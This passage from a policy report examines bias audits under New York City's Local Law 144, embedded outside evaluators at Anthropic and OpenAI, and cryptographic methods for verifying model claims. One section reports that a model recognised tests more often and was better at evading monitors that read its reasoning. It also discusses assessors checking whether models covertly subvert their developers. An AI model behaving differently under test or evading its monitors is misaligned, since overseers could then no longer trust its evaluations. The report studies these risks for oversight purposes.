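Pooling causes a different problem. An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and each of them can then publish the combined result. An employer that has used the tool must contribute its own data, but that may be a small part of the total:

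| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.0 |
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

With pooled data, the small employer can post a ratio of 0.96 although its own is 0.6. Pooling has a legitimate purpose, since a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit. But Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Some employers reported identical results for what seemed to be the same tool, possibly because the data were pooled.

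An auditor may use test data if there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports were based on test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results contained no information about how the tool treats real people.

Some companies nevertheless described their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, although the public version of the audit did not state how many applicants were in each group. Another company's auditor said that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

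### How many employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed any audits.

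| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The sample came mainly from employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so little can be inferred from it about shops, warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study, which probably raised the share with an audit. But the students didn't apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

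The 95% of employers with missing audits did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition, for example because their recruiters give more weight to interviews. Two employers can use the same tool and correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit, depending on how they weigh its results, which an outsider cannot see. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which a missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor a breach.

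The employers' replies show how much depends on their own judgement of whether the law covers them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That may be an effect of the law, but a count of audits would not show it.

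The audits that employers publish may also be the more favourable ones. Of the 386 impact ratios that the Cornell researchers found, only nine were below 0.8. But in interviews for a related study, auditors said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That share is higher partly because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted.

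### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, published an audit of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations.

The 17 potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells such audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. The violations are also only potential, and several may concern the same company. Even so, the difference is large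 enough to suggest that DCWP's review was superficial.

DCWP had also chosen companies that were unusually easy to check, taking all 32 from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company on those lists had posted something, so the review could not find an employer that had ignored the law altogether.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, but received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's public information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP also kept incomplete records of complaints, so it could not always tell what a complaint was about or how it was resolved.

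A working telephone line would have been of limited help. Rejected applicants, like Europeans who object to AI training on their posts, can rarely tell whether a company has broken the rules. They don't know whether software ranked them or how much the ranking counted, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply.

*Null Compliance* states that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that DCWP had rarely done it. To show how proactive enforcement might work, the Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and complaints to the FTC for employers and vendors that the law might cover.

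### A shortage of expertise and a failure to use it

DCWP acknowledged that it had limited technical ability, but hiring engineers would not have solved two of its problems. It did not consistently consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which could help, about whether a tool fell under the law, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. DCWP also did not use the "Enforcement Workbook", its own written procedure for reviewing audits.

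A clerk with a checklist and a calculator could have caught many of the faults in the audits, without an engineer, and asked the employer to explain them. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date on which the employer first used the tool in 86% of the audits, although employers must disclose it. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the rule requires. In some tables, the selection rates didn't match the numbers of applicants beside them.

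An employer's claim that its tool is not covered is harder to check, but an inspector would still mostly need records. If an employer says its recruiters treat the software's ranking as a minor factor, an inspector could ask for the rankings and the interview list for one job. If the recruiters interviewed 48 of the 50 highest-ranked applicants and none of the 400 below them, the claim would be hard to believe.

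Technical skill matters more for judging whether an auditor used suitable data, or whether a tool has changed so much since its last audit that the result is out of date. These cases are probably rare enough for DCWP to borrow an expert from the technology office for each one.

### The city's reply and the changes of 2026

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix how it handles complaints, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. If it keeps these promises, it will catch more faults in the audits that employers publish.

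DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The limited resources are an understandable reason, but the lack of evidence is a weak one, because DCWP had hardly looked for any.

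The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when the FTC ordered Rite Aid to destroy its face recognition models. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given DCWP more money, staff and technical capacity, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports.

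DCWP also has a new data research division, which helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash for its workers. In Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*, the division's leader described plans to strengthen enforcement of wage and hour rules. The same analysts could presumably check a table of selection rates, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that DCWP had fined anyone under Local Law 144.

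More staff would not make the audits more informative, because an employer could still publish a ratio based on the median score, or on data that came mostly from other companies. DCWP wrote the rules on these points and could amend them, for example by requiring each employer to report its own results at the cut-off it uses. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a public register, where employers would have to file an audit before using a tool. A register would make late audits easy to spot, but it would not reveal employers that wrongly decide they are exempt. To reduce that problem, *Null Compliance* proposes that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

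The New York City Council has so far ordered more research. *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

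## Outside auditors inside the leading AI companies

New York's hiring law relies on auditors who usually cannot see inside the software they audit. For the most advanced AI models, researchers and some of the companies instead favour having independent specialists work inside the company, read its internal records and test unreleased models. A government without engineers could then rely on their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to such arrangements in 2026. The first reports show that auditors working inside a company can find things no outside test would reveal. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication, and there is no public sign that a regulator has seen it.

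Many governments could use outside auditors' help. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance.

### The proposal of January 2026

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, check what frontier developers claim about safety and security. The paper counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, they would check the company's claims and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

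Outside auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the company before release and because a safeguard may depend on staff or procedures that testing the model would not reveal. Such an auditor at xAI could have asked which products each of Grok's filters covered and how often the filters failed. X's assurances to India's IT ministry, as officials relayed them, included neither detail.

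Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Judge risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
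| 3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The auditor's access would depend on the level and scope of the audit. It could include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

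Only a level 4 audit rules out deception, so with any audit that is feasible today, the company may have hidden something important. Even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

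To keep auditors independent, the paper proposes requiring them to disclose financial ties and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. It also proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It does not settle who should pay, but calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which now carry out this kind of assessment, so they have an interest in the demand for it as well as experience of its difficulties.

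### Licensed bodies and bank examiners

Under a related proposal, the state would license the private checkers. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the required outcomes, licenses private regulators, and requires companies to buy the services of one. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed letting the state's attorney general designate such bodies. The original version also gave developers certified by these bodies a defence against some lawsuits. The defence would give companies a reason to take part, but a lenient certificate could then harm the people the scheme is meant to protect.

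The EU has something similar for certain high-risk AI systems, such as some that identify people by their faces or fingerprints. Member states designate "notified bodies", independent organisations that examine a system's documentation and risk management before it goes on the market, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* Governments therefore decide who is qualified to do these audits, which they do not do for New York's hiring audits.

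In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access so they could verify its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training.

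The difference between the two essays matters because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while an evaluator invited in by a company can only publish findings, and the company can withdraw the invitation. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposed in November would let the government act on those findings.

A government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch. Britain has shown that a state can hire the necessary people. Its AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before release, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister's written answer of 3 December. But a public tester's expertise is of limited use if companies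 can refuse the test, as Anthropic did in September when it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### METR's access at Anthropic

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has the deepest access so far. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person METR team. They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and they have company equipment and desks. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture on more limited terms.

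Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. METR may then say that it has removed something and whether its conclusions depended on the removed information.

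For an earlier review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, METR had worked only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). With deeper access, METR gained the right to publish but saw far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Better access for an auditor therefore does not necessarily mean the public learns more.

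### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Transluce is a non-profit lab that examines AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings. All four can publish, but OpenAI can have confidential information removed and ask them to delay publication.

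| Assessor | What it may see | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Covers one training run at first |
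| Transluce | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased, their written reasoning, and selected tests of their behaviour | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a six-person Apollo team will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Each claim is specific enough for evidence to count against it. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely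 because the finding is unfavourable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. The work lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for further access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives the directors evidence that management might prefer to withhold, but unlike a regulator, the directors have duties to OpenAI.

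Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly committed to giving a regulator the full reports. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access, but Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's agreements with its assessors fall short of that pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The assessors had not published results from these agreements by early December.

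### What METR found at Anthropic

METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI does more of the work of improving AI, a company may have less time to discover dangers before the next model arrives. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews, took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, which is only about half a year's work for one person.

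On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR based this mainly on an index of many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

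Readers cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

METR's access was most useful for comparing Anthropic's public statements with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would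 have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was not necessarily false, but an outsider could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Before METR had this access, its original review of Anthropic's February risk report had found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR (2026) published that review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, so readers could see what the company had to correct.

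Audit reports can be published without heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The report concerned misbehaviour by AI agents, and information about this probably helps competitors less than information about how quickly a company is improving its models.

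### Models that recognise a test

An auditor also needs inside access because the model may behave differently during a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. This can happen without any cheating by the company, because test scenarios are often artificial and a model can learn to recognise them and respond as its trainers would like.

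A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken a clean result. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Let *r* be the share of tests it recognises and *p* its failure rate when it suspects nothing:

failure rate in testing = (1 − *r*) × *p*

After 300 tests without a failure, an auditor would normally put the failure rate at no more than about 1%. But if the model recognised 90% of them as tests, only about 30 were informative, and the failure rate could be as high as 10%. If it recognised all of them, the auditor would learn nothing about how it behaves in situations it treats as real.

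The auditor rarely knows *r*. A model's reasoning sometimes includes remarks that it may be in a test, and an auditor who can read the reasoning can count them, but the model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to the same system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the model did not recognise a test.

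Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons not to rely on tests of a finished model: the model may recognise that it is being tested, it may do serious harm inside the company before release, and much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. An assessor embedded in the company can look for misbehaviour in records of the model's real work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. With access to the model's internals, the assessor can also try to suppress the signals by which the model recognises tests and see whether its behaviour changes.

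This problem is less serious for some of the promises companies make to regulators. A filter that compares uploads with a list of banned images applies the same rule in a test as in ordinary use. A language model that decides whether to help a user, or an agent that works for hours without supervision, can more easily behave differently in the two settings.

### An early trial of an assurance method

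Auditors also need an agreed way of working. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed one and tried it out. They use "assurance" for a review of both a system and the process that produced it, which ideally takes place throughout development and helps the organisation to improve. Their method has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage
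- interview questions for everyone involved, from managers to the people the system affects
- a scale for rating the organisation's practices and the system's results
- a template for the final report

The researchers applied the method to a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a tool that a public agency used to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is sound, usable in different organisations and good at finding problems specific to a system. They also found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of the review matters.

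This is weak evidence that the method would work at a frontier developer. The people who designed the method also ran both trials, and the experts judged how useful it seemed without applying it to their own systems. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it needs larger and longer studies. But for a regulator with no technical staff, the interview questions may be the most useful part, because an official can ask who approved a safeguard and request the record without understanding how the model works.

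### Independence, scale and secrecy

METR and Transluce accept no payment from the companies for these assessments, so the usual concern about auditors depending on a client's fees applies less to them. However, Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that accountants with such close personal ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

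Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may improve OpenAI's models, but a court should not treat it as an independent audit.

Accounting offers a partial remedy. In Enron's last full year before it collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting and other work for the company than from the audit. In 2002, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. Listed companies and brokers fund most of the board's budget through fees. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

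Companies can also pay for an audit without choosing the auditor, as they do when Ofcom appoints a "skilled person" under Britain's Online Safety Act. A levy on all frontier developers would work similarly. Public funding would make auditors even less dependent on the companies but more dependent on a government budget, and a government that wants to attract AI companies may not welcome bad findings either.

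Few organisations are qualified to audit leading AI companies. METR is assessing Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the findings on both. Accreditation could keep out bad auditors but would not create more good ones, and strict requirements might favour the few that already exist. Long-term public funding would help more because it would let organisations train people before they had a contract.

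Making companies or auditors liable for harm could discourage careless work. One developer's regulatory blueprint includes liability for severe harm, without blanket immunity. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this the part that would give the blueprint's other duties consequences. But the blueprint treats liability as a single principle and leaves others to work out a usable legal standard. A victim would still have to show what went wrong, and the evidence might be in the part of the audit that the company removed.

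Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to secret audits in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might escape human control, and companies seldom make standard claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute. If each auditor relies on private judgement, other researchers cannot find the mistakes or develop better standards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly answers this by proposing that developers be made to state specific safety claims and that assessors try to disprove them. Cotra's objection applies less to the compliance promises that regulators usually receive, because whether a company has deleted a file or put a filter on an app is a much clearer question than whether a future model will try to subvert its developer.

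On 27 November, a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking to see the report in confidence by 11 December.

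Byrne's argument is strong. Anthropic has given a good reason for not publishing the evidence, but not for withholding it from public officials who would keep it confidential. Regulators such as Ofcom already receive trade secrets in confidence. The company could fairly ask for protection against leaks, such as a rule that officials read the report on its premises and take no copies.

### What the regulator still has to do

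A regulator needs far fewer engineers to review an audit than to conduct one, but it still needs some expertise. New York's consumer protection department reviewed finished audits and missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors later found in them.

The regulator first has to compare the audit's scope with the company's promise. For example, METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's research is not evidence that Claude, the company's chatbot, refuses a particular kind of harmful request, although a company might cite such work as a sign of general trustworthiness. The regulator also needs to know the date of the audit, which version of the model the auditors examined, and whether the company has since changed anything the findings depended on.

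Someone on the staff must know enough statistics to ask how the result would change under other reasonable assumptions. METR's figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis included other developers, and an official who saw only the first number would have trusted it too much. If an auditor reports no failures, the official should also ask what share of the tests the model seemed to recognise.

The regulator should also be able to have one important finding repeated by an expert with no connection to the first auditor. The expert would need the unredacted evidence and, for some findings, the same version of the model, so the law must require the company to keep both. If the company refuses access, the regulator should treat the finding as unverified, however good the first auditor's reputation.

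## Attested tests and zero-knowledge proofs

Companies closely guard their models' weights, so outsiders struggle to check claims about those models. Two research prototypes from 2025 let a company prove some claims about a model without handing it over. One uses hardware that signs the result of a test, and the other uses a mathematical proof. Either could show that a particular model gave particular results, but a regulator would still have to check that the test was good and that users get the same model.

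### Hashes, signatures and enclaves

The hardware prototype combines three tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A common type is 64 characters long, however large the file. A company that publishes the hash of its model's weights reveals nothing useful about them, but it cannot later pass off a different model as the same one, because nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

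A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a message and whether anyone has changed it since. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and others check it with the matching public key. A valid signature does not show that the message is true.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware computes a hash of the software that starts inside the enclave and signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the hash. Someone who trusts the hardware's maker can therefore find out remotely which program is running in the enclave.

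### One audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run a safety test in an enclave when the company and the auditor do not trust each other. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test, which consists of data (the questions) and code (the program that asks them and scores the answers). The audit then takes five steps:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs an attestation of both.
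2. The company and the auditor each check the attestation. The company then encrypts its model's weights for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test.
3. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a closed-off area, so that neither the model nor the test code can tamper with the rest of the software.
4. The enclave computes the hashes of the weights, the test code and the test data. The hardware signs a statement that ties them to a single overall result.
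5. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.

The company never sees the questions, so it cannot adjust the model to those questions alone. A regulator could reuse the same secret test on several companies and after each update. The auditor has to encrypt the test again for each run, so the company cannot quietly repeat the test until it gets a good score.

The pseudocode differs slightly from this description. It computes one hash for the test code and data together, which works just as well because a change to either changes the hash. It also signs only the hashes and publishes the result unsigned. A real system would have to sign the result too, or someone could put a false score next to a genuine signature.

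A regulator who receives the signed statement has to check five things:

- The signature matches the hardware maker's public key.
- The enclave ran the published software, on a version of the hardware and firmware without known security faults.
- The hash of the test matches the test that the regulator approved.
- The hash of the weights matches the one the company has registered for its product.
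- The result meets the limit that the regulator set, and the date is recent enough.

A program can make the first four checks in seconds, so an official needs no engineering skills to run them. But an engineer has to inspect the published enclave software once, because a fault in it could affect every audit.

### Speed and cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's cloud service with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (how often a model gives toxic replies). They also ran the model without an enclave and on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for AI.

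| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the paper's prices, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The paper puts the extra cost at 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost, so most of the increase over the GPU comes from running the model on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

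If a regulator wanted 2,995 tests with 200-token replies, the enclave would take nearly four days to run them, at a cost of only about $35. A company could shorten the wait by using several machines.

A more serious limitation is that the enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers tested a copy with its parameters rounded to four bits. The toxicity results were almost identical (12 of 500 replies for the rounded copy and 13 for the full model), but the rounded copy did worse on MMLU. Rounding can also bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. The prototype can sign a statement that a rounded copy came from a particular original, but this does not show that the two behave alike. A regulator should therefore insist on a test of the version that users get.

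### A zero-knowledge proof in small numbers

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else, and it doesn't rely on special hardware. The company first commits to its model, then proves something about it, and others verify the proof.

Suppose a filter gives a request 4 points if the photograph shows a real person and 5 if the user asks for nudity. It blocks any request with 8 points or more. The company wants to keep the weights 4 and 5 secret. Each calculation below keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

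To commit to the weights, the company picks two random numbers, 7 and 1, which it also keeps secret. It uses the weights and the random numbers as exponents and publishes the results:

2^4 × 3^7 = 34,992, remainder 9

2^5 × 3^1 = 96, remainder 4

A user then asks for a nude image of a real person. The company announces that the filter gave the request 9 points, and as proof it reveals the sum of its random numbers, 8. To verify this, the regulator multiplies the two published numbers and compares the result with one calculated from the company's answer:

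9 × 4 = 36, remainder 13

2^9 × 3^8 = 3,359,232, remainder 13

The remainders match because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. If the company had announced 3 points with the same proof, the second remainder would have been 2, and the regulator would have rejected the claim. The regulator learns that the weights add up to 9, but not what each one is.

With numbers this small, the company could easily find another "sum" that makes a false score pass. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this. Real systems must also handle steps in a neural network that aren't addition or multiplication, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. For these, the company proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

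### From small models to large ones

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a system that organises such proofs into an audit. In their example, a bank must show that its credit scores come from an approved model. The bank commits to the model, and each proof shows the auditor that this model produced a given score from data on an approved list, without revealing the model itself.

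The researchers proved single answers from small models on a desktop-class computer:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 110 | 0.4–0.6 seconds |
| Credit risk | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds |
| Image recognition, five sizes | 415,000 to 3.5 million | 7.7–7.9 seconds |

For the income and credit models, checking a proof took at most about a third of a second, and the proofs were no larger than 33 kilobytes. But the income model normally answers in about five millionths of a second, so proving an answer took roughly 100,000 times as long as producing it. The image models all took nearly the same time to prove because the software padded all five calculations to the same size, so these results don't show that larger models take no longer to prove.

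Other researchers have since proved answers from models more than 100,000 times as large. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a paper from March 2026, measured an earlier system, zkLLM. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) introduced a faster system for models of around 30 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which handles a model with about 400 billion parameters.

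| System | Model size in parameters | Proving speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | Yes |

Sable and FlashProve were tested on different hardware and prove different things, so their speeds are not directly comparable. A Sable proof covers a whole reply. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, according to Solberg, although an optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. A regulator who wants to know whether a model refused a request needs a proof that covers the whole reply.

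Proofs for large models are still expensive compared with ordinary use. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. This is affordable for an audit. Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so 3,000 proofs would cost about $192. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

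These systems also prove the behaviour of a copy of the model modified to use only whole numbers, because the usual arithmetic in AI models can give slightly different results on different hardware. Solberg's copy chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Unless the company serves the copy to its users, the proof covers a slightly different model from the one they use.

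In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving randomly chosen parts of the calculation that the company actually ran, within a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, however, a company could skip just under half of the calculation and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth requires more samples and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. Song's main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

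### A promise about undressing, tested both ways

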